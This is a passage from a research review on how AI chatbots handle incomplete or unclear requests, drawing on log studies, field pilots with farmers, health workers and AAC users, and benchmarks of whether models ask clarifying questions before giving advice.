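A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on the user's instructions. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The researchers then compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and controlled for whether the user worked in software.

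Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions. Users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

The rating measures knowledge of the task rather than skill at programming or polished writing. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts and notice when it gets one wrong. In sessions that produced code, people outside software-related jobs reached verified success almost as often as people in them (29% against 34%). Novices therefore seem to have a similar difficulty to the barrister with the broken boiler.

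The gap may be exaggerated, because Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts that showed how their sessions went. It judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice.

Practice with chatbots may help too. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index that more experienced users are more likely to get successful responses, and attributes this to habits they have developed. But people who kept getting poor answers may have quit before becoming experienced users.

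### Health advice in four countries

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) looks most closely at what happens when real users leave out medical facts. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete histories. These contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health.

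Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of each health reply from 1 to 7, based on how likely harm was, how serious it could be, and whether the reply included suitable warnings. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers called a score of 3 or below high-risk. The most common score was 7, but 20.6% to 26.3% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The high-risk rate was 8% to 12% for general health information, 33% to 40% for questions about symptoms, and 40% to 48% for questions about a particular condition and its care.

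These figures are Gemini's risk ratings, and nobody knows how many users were harmed. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, which suggests that most of these ratings were justified. This check could not show how many dangerous replies Gemini failed to flag.

#### Facts from earlier conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also tested how much the missing context mattered. For 5,657 conversations, they compiled a profile of the user from health-related facts in that person's earlier conversations, then had Gemini rate the same replies again using the profile. The share rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk.

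One user in India asked about toning muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting. Gemini scored this advice 6, then 1 once it was given the information that the user had once had surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia more likely. In every country, the high-risk share rose most for fitness conversations, by 26 to 30 percentage points. People asking about exercise probably see little reason to mention an old operation.

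Gemini's instructions for the second rating may account for part of the increase, because they required it to look for vulnerabilities in the profile and allowed it to take off a point for users who had several. The researchers reply that its separate ratings of likelihood, severity and warnings also got worse, even though their scales had not changed. But those ratings are not an independent check, because Gemini gave them after the same search for vulnerabilities.

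The facts needed to avoid harm were usually in the user's history. An assistant with a good memory could have used them without asking anything, and one without access to earlier conversations could have asked, "Have you had any operations or long-term illnesses?" The researchers did not record whether ChatGPT had failed to ask a question, so the study can't show how often asking would have prevented the harm. A question would not have been the main remedy in some of the worst cases, such as when ChatGPT advised diet and exercise for a user with severe anaemia, or gave a pregnant user specific drug doses without telling her to consult anyone. Asking would probably have helped more in some of the 32 conversations where ChatGPT offered or encouraged a diagnosis without enough information or adequate safeguards.

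#### Newer models

The high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The table shows the two ends of that series and the newest model in the study, as percentages of health conversations:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9 | 28.9 | 13.8 |
| Brazil | 6.2 | 34.6 | 29.7 |
| Nigeria | 4.6 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
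| Pakistan | 22.2 | 37.1 | 23.7 |

The GPT-5.2 figures are the least reliable because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. Among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the high-risk rate rose from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1, so a change in who was using ChatGPT does not fully explain the rise before GPT-5.2.

The newer models did not necessarily give worse advice. A conversation gets the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations have more chances to count as high-risk. If every reply had a 5% chance of a high-risk rating, 14% of conversations with three replies would be high-risk, compared with 34% of those with eight. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer and may answer questions that older ones refused. They claim only that risk did not fall as ChatGPT improved. Comparing the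 share of high-risk replies in conversations of similar length would show whether the advice itself became more dangerous.

### How often models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots ask questions, using logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person plays the assistant and another the user. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose of each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a small sample.

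The paper's headline result is that models were a third as likely as humans to ask for clarification. The humans were the chatbots' own users, who asked in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the models. People playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked in only 2% of their turns, so the models asked about as often as human assistants did, although the conversations were about different things.

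The models did much worse on follow-up questions, which ask for more information without suggesting that anything was unclear. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants in MultiWOZ. An assistant can ask about insulin without being confused by the patient's message, so the gap in follow-up questions is probably better evidence of how well models draw out missing facts.

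The models often answered more than the user had asked for instead of asking for clarification. They gave these overlong answers in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. The user then has to find the part that applies, as with ChatGPT's reply to the vomiting patient.

The users had to resolve many misunderstandings themselves. They corrected the model or restated their request in roughly a fifth of their turns, compared with at most 7% when the assistant was a person. In WildChat, 12% of opening messages were corrections or restatements, and after such an opening, the chance that the next message would also be one rose to 30%. Early misunderstandings may lead to later ones, or some requests may be difficult throughout.

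Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat, chosen by a model that predicted whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or add something. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the expected kind of question in only about 2% of the cases that called for one. The test is a little harsh, because the expected reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a question, and many people would be happy with a list of causes. But a few debatable examples can't explain a rate as low as 2%.

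Those models are now old, and some newer logs look better. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

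Users interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. Claude Code might have avoided some of these by asking first. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. New users more often approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt, but they may also miss mistakes that an experienced user would catch.

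Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A complex task can also be clearly specified, so asking more about complex tasks doesn't show that Claude notices when a simple-looking request leaves something out. Claude Code's users, like the farmers with a high *q* in the maize example, are easy to question, since most use it for software and can probably say which database they mean.

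### People who leave no logs

Many people never appear in logs because they don't use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 51% said they never use them, including 34% of people aged 18 to 29 and 77% of those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*). The number of users is growing, though. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts the share of users at about a third in 2024, based on a slightly different question.

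When asked about possible reasons for not using chatbots, 83% of non-users cited a lack of interest, 79% worries about their personal information and 76% distrust of the answers. Fewer (55%) said they didn't know how to use a chatbot, and 29% called this a major reason. The 55% represent about 28% of all US adults, and probably include many of the people who would have the most trouble writing a request.

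Logs also give little weight to people who tried a chatbot and gave up. Someone who typed one question, couldn't follow the answer and never came back contributes a single conversation, while a software developer may contribute thousands.

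## Field studies with people who have low literacy or a communication disability

Field studies reach some of the people whom conversation logs miss, because a charity or research team takes a chatbot to them and shows them how to use it. Several of these studies cover voice services for farmers and health workers who find typing hard, and others cover tools that finish sentences for people who cannot speak and can type only slowly. In both cases the software guesses at words the user did not type, so a message can contain errors before a model answers it.

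### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, which farmers could reach by phone call, WhatsApp or app. All five had the same basic design. A spoken question goes through roughly these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the recording into text.
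2. Translation software turns the text into English, which most models handle best.
3. A search program looks through a library of approved documents for passages that bear on the question.
4. A language model writes an answer from those passages.
5. The software translates the answer back and reads it aloud.

In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) tested a similar service with village health workers in India and recorded some of its mistakes. The Hindi words for breath (*saans*) and mother-in-law (*saas*) sound alike, and speech recognition turned a question about a newborn's slow breathing into one about the baby's slow mother-in-law. In another message, "weight" became "devotional song". Translation also caused a failure. The workers' job title, ASHA, is also a Hindi word for hope, and when the software translated it that way, the chatbot could not answer.

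The search can also return irrelevant material when the text is right. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, estimate that 71% of what their farming chatbot retrieved was relevant to the question. In one case it confused bacterial blight with coffee late blight. Even when the text and the search results are right, the answer may be hard to follow. People who tried ASHABot before its launch found its Hindi "too pure", so the team switched to translation software that produced more everyday wording.

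If each of the five steps preserved the meaning 95% of the time, and nothing corrected the mistakes, only 77% of questions would come through with their meaning intact. A later step can sometimes correct an earlier mistake. ASHABot's model received both the Hindi transcript and the English translation. When a question about slow breathing reached it as one about a slow mother-in-law, it replied that there might be a translation error and then explained what to do about slow breathing. It could do this because the question was absurd. If the software had replaced one vaccine's name with another's, the question would have looked sensible.

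### Farmers in Kenya

Farmer.Chat comes from the organisation Digital Green. Singh and colleagues concentrate on Kenya, where it started in October 2023 and gained 8,805 users, who sent more than 225,500 questions. It accepted text and voice messages and ran mainly on GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 for some steps. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* later reports over a million users in five countries and newer models, so the detailed figures from Kenya describe an early version.

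Nearly half of the questions in Kenya were about dairy cattle or chickens, and questions about pests and diseases rose sharply in March and April, the peak of the growing season. Farmer.Chat answered about 75% of all questions. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the rest, and it classified 66% as farming questions that the library did not cover well enough, 23% as unrelated to farming, and 11% as questions about crops the service did not support.

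These figures suggest that gaps in the library caused more failures than unclear requests did. But the figures leave out questions that Farmer.Chat misunderstood and answered anyway. In a separate automatic check, 18% of answers scored low on relevance to the question. Some of the questions that seemed unrelated to farming may also have been farming questions that were garbled in transcription.

GPT-4 also scored more than 20,000 messages for clarity, from 1 to 3. It rated 53% of messages from the most active 5% of users as clear and 5.3% as unclear. The most common rating for everyone else's messages was "somewhat clear". The message "Coffee spraying" got the lowest score. "When is the time to plant corn?" got the highest, although the answer depends on where the farm is and when the rains come. (Farmer.Chat could get some of this from the user's location.) The score therefore mostly measures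 wording, and a question that leaves out an essential fact can still get the highest score.

Singh and colleagues think users learned to write clearer questions with practice. The evidence is weak, since the average score stayed close to 2.25 throughout and the improvement came mainly from the heaviest users. Farmers who found it hard to phrase a question may have stopped asking. In interviews and group discussions, people with few digital skills said they struggled to phrase questions in a way the chatbot could handle, became frustrated and used it less.

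Many users also found it hard to think of a follow-up question and asked only one question per topic. In February 2024 the team added suggested follow-up questions that users could send with a tap, and at peak times these made up over 45% of all interactions. A farmer who taps a suggestion doesn't have to word the question himself, and the list may remind him of something he had not thought to ask. Tapping does less to inform the chatbot about his farm, because he is only sending it another question to answer.

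Krishi Sathi, an Indian farming chatbot, takes the opposite approach. It is designed to collect details from the farmer over several turns before it searches for an answer (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025, *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering*). This is closer to how an agronomist would handle a report of yellow maize, but the extra turns are harder for farmers who find each message an effort.

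Farmers rated the services favourably. Collis and colleagues surveyed 800 farmers and report a net promoter score of about 60, meaning the share very likely to recommend the services exceeded the share unlikely to by about 60 percentage points. Singh and colleagues held group discussions with 199 active users and, later, 20 women who lead farmers' groups. Some said the advice had improved their yields or saved them a vet's fee. These accounts come from people who kept using the service, and nobody compared their harvests with those of similar farmers who did not use it. Even satisfied users wanted plainer answers. One 55-year-old woman asked for simple English and less mathematics, because some farmers had never been to school.

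### Health workers in Rajasthan

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village volunteers who advise families on pregnancy, vaccination and baby care after three to four weeks of initial training. Ramjee and colleagues gave 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan access to ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot, for 107 days in 2024. ASHABot ran on GPT-4 and answered from a library of government guidelines and training material. Fifteen nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs, agreed to answer the questions it could not.

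Ramjee and colleagues describe ASHAs as having low literacy, but of the 18 they interviewed, 15 had at least finished twelfth grade. Some of these women had trouble typing Hindi, whose script is awkward to enter on a phone. The logs show that the women mostly avoided typing. Of 1,761 messages, 1,040 were suggested questions that they tapped, 470 were voice recordings and 251 were typed. One woman sent 555 of the messages, so the totals partly reflect her habits.

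The women found follow-up questions hard to formulate, as the Kenyan farmers did, and the suggestions introduced them to terms such as "toxoplasmosis". A list of suggestions is probably the best help available for someone who wants to learn about pregnancy but has no particular question. But her choice from the list is weaker evidence of what she wanted to know, because the software wrote those 1,040 questions. A woman who taps one may be curious about it, or she may have picked it because it was the closest to a question she found too hard to type.

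ASHABot replied "I don't know" to 264 questions, 16.4% of those it classed as clinical. Voice recordings made up 38.3% of these failures but only 26.7% of all messages, partly because of regional dialects and background noise. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem with voice, because the other messages include questions that the software wrote for users to tap, and it could presumably answer most of those.

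Whenever ASHABot answered a voice message with "I don't know", it also showed its transcript of the recording, so that the woman could see what had gone wrong and try again. Some women lost confidence when they saw how inaccurate the transcripts were. One who mostly used voice messages decided to ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give, in case a misunderstanding led her to give the wrong one. She was right to be careful, because ASHABot showed the transcript only when it failed to answer. If it transcribed her question incorrectly and answered a different one, she could have detected the error only from the answer.

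The arrangement with the nurse-midwives largely failed. ASHABot sent them 6,915 requests for help, and they accepted 1,491. It passed on an answer only when at least three of them agreed, which happened for 19 of the 264 questions and took 59 hours on average. By then the ASHA had usually found out some other way. The nurse-midwives got nothing for the extra work, and some feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing.

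The nurse-midwives also could not answer many of the questions as written. Some ASHAs asked about the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for a mother or a newborn. Another asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, which depends on the pregnancy. In person, a nurse-midwife would have asked for the missing details, but ASHABot gave her no way to write back. The design therefore prevented her from asking clarifying questions, which was probably the most useful thing she had to offer.

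In interviews with 18 ASHAs and 10 nurse-midwives, all active users of ASHABot, some described questions they had decided not to send, which the chatbot's logs could not have shown. One ASHA typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to ASHABot was writing the replies. Another did not ask about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to her. Others told the chatbot things they had hidden from their supervisors. One had given two babies each other's vaccines in a crowded session and asked ASHABot what to do.

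### Broken English in Singapore and Roman script in Nepal

Language models seem to cope well with fragmentary English when little depends on the details. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (Teng, 2026), seven migrant women who care for elderly people in Singapore each talked to a chatbot called Sophia about a stressful experience at work. Four said they could communicate with it despite their limited English. They often wrote short or ungrammatical messages and were surprised at how much it understood. One said that even when they told it very little, it could reply with "a long long thing that is correct". Three had trouble at first writing detailed messages in English and were more comfortable in their own languages. One could not understand some words in Sophia's replies.

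These findings come from interviews and a single guided session of 60 to 90 minutes per person, and only the women judged whether Sophia had understood them. Sophia's task was also relatively easy, because a sympathetic reply to someone who is exhausted requires few facts. Sophia had instructions to decline requests for medical, legal or financial advice, where a missing detail would have mattered more.

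A much larger study in Nepal used expert raters and had less encouraging results. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) drew on workshops held across the country from October 2023 to February 2024, in which 9,035 people asked GPT-3.5 questions on their own devices. Specialists rated the responses to 14,132 of these questions. They found 62.1% accurate, but only 35.1% both accurate and free of other faults, such as leaving out something important or replying in the wrong language. The most common fault was incompleteness, much of it caused by the researchers' own length limit, which cut off 65% of the responses mid-sentence.

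About 84% of the questions were in Nepali, compared with 73.5% of the responses, so at least one question in ten was answered in a different language. The script was also a problem, because most participants typed Nepali in Roman letters, as people often do on phones, instead of its usual Devanagari. Nepali has no single agreed spelling in Roman letters, and models are trained on far less of it in that form than in Devanagari.

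To see whether a better model would help, Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 100 of the questions. It answered 50 accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5, and 21 of GPT-4's answers were inaccurate. In 17 of those 21, it had answered a Roman-script question in Roman script. It did better when it answered such questions in Devanagari. This suggests that GPT-4 could often read Roman-script Nepali but had more trouble writing it. If so, matching the user's script made the answers worse. A developer could have the model write in Devanagari and use ordinary software to convert the result to Roman script.

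The sample of 100 is small and apparently harder than average, since GPT-3.5 was accurate on 62% of the full set. Both models are old. But the result is a good example of a model handling its users' language poorly, which is a different problem from low literacy. About 72% of the participants had a high-school education or a degree, and most could have read a Devanagari answer easily.

### The person in the middle

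Many people with low literacy have someone else enter their request into the computer. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, studied this in Kenya, where the eCitizen website offers more than 22,000 government services, mostly in English. They interviewed six users and held a discussion with eleven others, including two support staff. Like the Singapore study, this one relies on what participants said, and the researchers did not test any AI system.

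Students applying for loans described going to cyber cafés because the forms were too long and complicated to complete on a phone. During application periods the queues are long and the attendants hurry, and some students have lost funding because of the attendants' typing mistakes. A tax support officer estimated that over half of the traffic to the tax service comes from cyber cafés. She described taxpayers who qualified for an exemption, but the attendant misunderstood the rules and filed a nil return, which declares that the taxpayer earned nothing. The attendant had filed a return, as the customer asked, without finding out what the customer needed. An AI system that filled in the same form from the same request could easily make the same mistake.

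Other intermediaries do much better. The Farmer.Chat users who reported the most benefit were people in leadership roles, such as lead farmers, who each support 15 to 30 others. A lead farmer can look at a neighbour's maize, ask which leaves turned yellow first, put the question in terms the chatbot can handle, and explain the answer without the mathematics. She also knows the neighbour and will probably hear about it if the advice fails, whereas the café attendant has a queue and may never see the customer again.

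Farmer.Chat's 8,805 Kenyan users include government advisers, lead farmers and ordinary farmers, and Singh and colleagues don't report separate success rates for people who read with difficulty. The service may reach many more farmers than it has users, but its figures don't show how well someone with low literacy would manage alone.

Intermediaries can be wrong, too. ASHABot advised its most active user that iron tablets should be taken in the morning on an empty stomach. She had learned to recommend taking them at night after food, so she checked with her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the chatbot was right. Intermediaries also learn things the user might prefer to keep private, such as a tax record or a question about contraception.

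### Turning a few letters into a sentence

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease, gradually paralyses the body and can take away speech while leaving a person's thinking largely intact. Some people with ALS type by looking at letters on a screen while a camera tracks their eyes. They usually type fewer than ten words a minute, compared with up to 190 in speech. Eye typing is a form of *augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC), which covers any method that supports or replaces speech.

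*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) presents SpeakFaster, which lets people type only the first letter of each word. To say "I saw him play in the bedroom", the user types "ishpitb". A language model then suggests five sentences that fit both the letters and the conversation so far, and the user picks one for the device to speak. In simulations, the initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of sentences when the model had the earlier turns of the conversation, and for about a third when it did not.

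If none of the five sentences is right, the user can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model will revise all five suggestions. Or, if only one word in a suggestion is wrong, she can select that word and choose a replacement. For "I saw him play in the backyard", she would select "backyard" and get a list of other words beginning with *b*. If neither method works, she can spell out the whole sentence.

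Two men with ALS tested SpeakFaster, one in a laboratory and the other in his normal surroundings. Their typing speeds, in words per minute, were:

| User and task | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory user, copying set dialogues | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Laboratory user, writing his own replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Field user, writing his own replies | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

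These are large gains for someone who communicates at four words a minute, but they come from only two people. The 46% increase could be due to chance, because the user wrote so few replies. The field user's usual speed came from 856 messages to relatives and carers over six months, but his SpeakFaster speed came from 27 phrases in test conversations with a researcher. The laboratory user also had about four hours of practice first.

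SpeakFaster replaces typing with reading and choosing. In the set dialogues, the laboratory user took almost 15 seconds per word with his usual keyboard and about 9 with SpeakFaster. Roughly 5 of those 9 seconds went on checking suggestions and other steps that an ordinary keyboard does not require. When he wrote his own replies, he took an average of 21 seconds to find and select the right sentence from the list. This was still worthwhile because typing each letter with his eyes took 3.5 to 5 seconds.

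Cai and colleagues also tested SpeakFaster with 19 people without disabilities, who typed on a phone. On average, they were 13% faster when copying dialogues and 10% slower when writing their own, with no significant difference across the two tasks combined. A developer who tested the idea only on colleagues who type easily might have dropped it.

The researchers' simulation had the opposite fault and overestimated how much people would save. It modelled an ideal user who never mistypes an initial or overlooks the right suggestion, and it predicted savings of over 60% of keystrokes. The two men with ALS saved about a third. The simulation was good at predicting which sentences would save the most effort, at least for the phone users.

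The same design may not help everyone with a communication disability. Both men had normal cognitive abilities and knew exactly what they wanted to say. Typing "ishpitb" requires a person to compose the whole sentence, hold it in mind and know each word's first letter, which many people with aphasia find difficult. Someone with dyslexia might type the initials easily but struggle to tell five similar sentences apart. A person with an intellectual disability might do better with pictures or a choice between two short phrases. A fair test for these users would need to measure whether they chose the message they meant, because a faster device that often speaks the wrong sentence would leave them worse off.

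Other designs require less input from the user but leave the listener more to interpret. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a system for people with total paralysis, who choose letters by blinking while a language model corrects typing errors and speeds up the input. In tests with ten participants, it was 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as three earlier methods. The test messages were basic needs such as "Hot" and "Curtain". Speed matters to someone who cannot move, but a carer who hears "Hot" still has to work out whether to open a window, remove a blanket or check for a fever.

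### Speed and control over one's own words

A language model could go much further than SpeakFaster by turning a single word into a full reply. Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, had 12 users of communication aids try this in three situations: extending a short reply, answering a question about their own life, and asking for help. The participants believed the suggestions could save them time and both physical and mental effort, but thought it important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences. Most found the suggestions useful, especially for requesting help, though sometimes none of the options was suitable.

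These are users' opinions after trying a prototype, and they do not show how much time anyone saved. They do point to something that words per minute cannot measure, which is whether the content of a message comes from the user. A request for help with a door can be generic, because the user only needs someone to open it. A reply to "What was your childhood like?" has to come from the person. A model with no information about her childhood can only suggest a plausible answer, and a tired user may accept it.

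The risk increases as the user supplies less. Seven initials in the right order rule out nearly every sentence except the intended one and a few similar ones, but the single word "childhood" rules out very little, so the model supplies most of the reply. Facilitated communication, in which a helper supported a disabled person's hand at a keyboard, is an unhappy precedent in speech therapy. When researchers showed the helper and the user different pictures, the typed answers named what the helper had seen. Most of the helpers were sincere and did not know they were writing the messages. A model that completes sentences does not guide the user's hand, and the user can reject its suggestions. But if rejecting them takes a lot of effort, a listener cannot tell whether a fluent reply is what the user meant or merely what she accepted.

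One remedy is to train the model on the user's own language. *I, Robot?* (2025) explores a communication aid built from one person's entire message history, through that person's detailed account of living with it. The study examines whether such a system reflects the user's identity, how constant logging affects control over their speech, and whether its suggestions might reveal private information in the wrong company. This last risk is a real drawback of personalisation, since a phrase that someone often uses with a partner or doctor could appear on the screen in front of an employer. A model that imitates someone's style perfectly can also still be wrong about what they want to say today.

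Another remedy is to let the user convey more than words. Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) built Speak Ease, which combines text, whatever speech the user has, information about who they are talking to, and the emotional tone they want. Choosing "angry" from a short list takes far less effort than typing an angry sentence, and it prevents the model from making a complaint sound polite. The researchers assessed the system with speech and language pathologists, whose approval does not guarantee that users would feel the words were their own.

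### Correcting a wrong guess

Both groups benefit when the system guesses what they want to say, because it spares them the part of communicating they find hardest. ASHAs tapped suggested questions four times as often as they typed their own, and SpeakFaster users got a whole sentence from a few letters. But when the guess is wrong, the user has to correct it by communicating in the same way that was hard the first time. The usual theory of when to ask a question accounts for the effort of answering it, and should also account for the effort of correcting a wrong guess.

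The two groups face different obstacles when they try to correct the software. An ASHA can repeat a question aloud in a few seconds, but the speech recognition that misheard her dialect will quite likely mishear it again. The man in the SpeakFaster laboratory could correct the software reliably, but only slowly. At 6.5 words a minute, he would need more than a minute to type "No, I meant the one in the bedroom", and by then the conversation has probably moved on.

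The users also differ in whether they can see the mistake. SpeakFaster displays the complete sentence before speaking it, so the user can read it first. A voice service usually goes straight from the recording to the answer, so a farmer who cannot read well has to infer from the answer how the software interpreted his question. If he asked about blight and the answer is about blight, he has no reason to suspect that it concerns a different kind.

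A voice service could instead read its interpretation of the question aloud and let the user confirm it with one tap. ASHABot did something similar when it stated its interpretation of the mother-in-law question before answering. Confirming every question would be tedious, but a few seconds of listening is worthwhile when the question is about which vaccine to give a baby. For someone who types with their eyes, a "none of these" button next to the suggestions would serve the same purpose. Selecting it takes about four seconds and lets the user reject a suggested sentence without writing another to explain why.

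## Behavioural tests: whether models ask before they answer

When a user leaves out a fact, the assistant has to ask for it. Reading the question back can catch a misheard word, but it won't supply the missing fact. Researchers test whether models ask by taking a complete request and removing something the answer depends on. They then check whether the model notices the gap, and whether it asks about the right thing.

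### Building an incomplete request

Early tests treated asking for clarification as a language exercise. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAMBER, from 2024, as a test of whether models could identify ambiguous requests and write clarifying questions. Newer tests often give the model a task without warning it that something is missing. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming exercises and omits information, removes a constraint or replaces precise wording with vague wording.

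Researchers need a list of questions worth asking to judge whether a model asked the right ones. ClarifyCodeBench, a programming test that *CONTRA* (2026) uses, has such a list for each task. Precision is the share of the model's questions that match the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model covers. If four questions are worth asking and the model asks five, two of which are on the list, its precision is 40% and its recall is 50%. The test also includes 80 complete tasks, which need no clarification, so every question the model asks about them lowers its precision. Without these tasks, a model that asked about everything could look better than it is.

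*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions, but that 80% to 95% of their replies gave an answer without asking a clarifying question. Claude models asked most often, but even they asked less when given background passages.

### Four patients with vague complaints

Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts besides the vomiting patient's. A 60-year-old man has stomach pain and nausea, which could come from his heart, and plans to "drink and sleep". A 25-year-old types "chest hurt". A patient with a sore calf suspects a pulled muscle, but has just had a long journey and takes hormonal contraception, so the cause could be a blood clot.

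In July 2026, the researchers ran each script once on three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then ran each script again with an instruction that, before giving advice, the model should ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed. The instruction also told the model to correct risky plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. It did not name any illness from the scripts.

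| What the model did | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice in its first reply | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

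Most models asked many questions even without the instruction, but often in the same message as the advice. All three told the calf patient how to treat a strained muscle before asking about the risk of a clot. In response to "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs. The models seem most likely to give advice too early when the opening message sounds harmless, so a patient who suggests a harmless explanation may get less scrutiny than one who only reports a pain.

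The scripts eventually reveal the important facts whether or not the model asks. Hua and colleagues therefore also ran the vomiting and calf cases with a simulated patient who disclosed medical facts only when asked, apart from a few scripted remarks about risky plans. The patient disclosed the long journey in all six calf conversations. The patient disclosed diabetes before the scripted remark about skipping insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction, and in none of three with it.

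The numbers are too small to show that the instruction made things worse, but telling a model to ask first clearly doesn't ensure that it asks about the decisive fact. One possible reason is that travel is a standard question about a swollen calf, whereas the standard questions about vomiting concern food, fever and diarrhoea. Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned skipping insulin, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem.

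This small, descriptive study had four cases in English and no comparison with human clinicians, and the research team scored the transcripts itself. It had no harmless cases, so it can't show how many unnecessary questions the instruction would cause for people with an ordinary stomach bug. Each combination was run only once, so chance could have affected any single result. The consumer version of ChatGPT had asked the same vomiting patient about major medical conditions less than three weeks earlier. The study shows that models can advise too early and that a short instruction can change this, but not how often models do this in real use.

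### Larger medical tests

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on a much larger set of cases than the four-patient study. All three researchers also worked on that study, so this is not independent confirmation. They rebuilt cases from medical conversations and consultations, revealed each patient's account in stages, and classified each reply by the action it recommended. At 74 of the 269 stages in the main test, the right action was to ask for more information.

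On average, the models did this 19.0% of the time. Telling them to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the figure to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before they had enough information.

These figures may leave out some replies that contained questions. Each reply received only one label, so one that gave advice and then asked a question could count as advice. The researchers also capped replies at about 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those without the instruction. Models often put their questions last, so the cap probably removed some of them.

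The models also often asked for information at the wrong time. Without the instruction, only 33.7% of the replies classified as asking for information came at a stage where asking was right. The instruction raised this to 71.7%. Rewarding models simply for asking more could therefore make them more annoying without making them much safer.

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) instead tests what models ask when they are told to interview the patient. The study based its simulated patients on emergency-department records and allowed each of 11 models ten rounds of questions. The models obtained 58% to 68% of the facts the patients could report, but only 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medicines, the category that would include diabetes and insulin.

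More capable models had no clear advantage. Claude Fable 5 obtained 63.9% of all the facts and GPT-5.6 obtained 66.1%, while MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, obtained 67.7%. But a higher percentage isn't always better, because some facts don't affect urgency. Zhu and colleagues limited the number of rounds partly because a model could otherwise improve its score by asking repetitive questions. After six rounds, every model had found less than 39% of the facts about history and medicines. Someone who is vomiting may not stay for ten rounds.

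### When a relative plays down the symptoms

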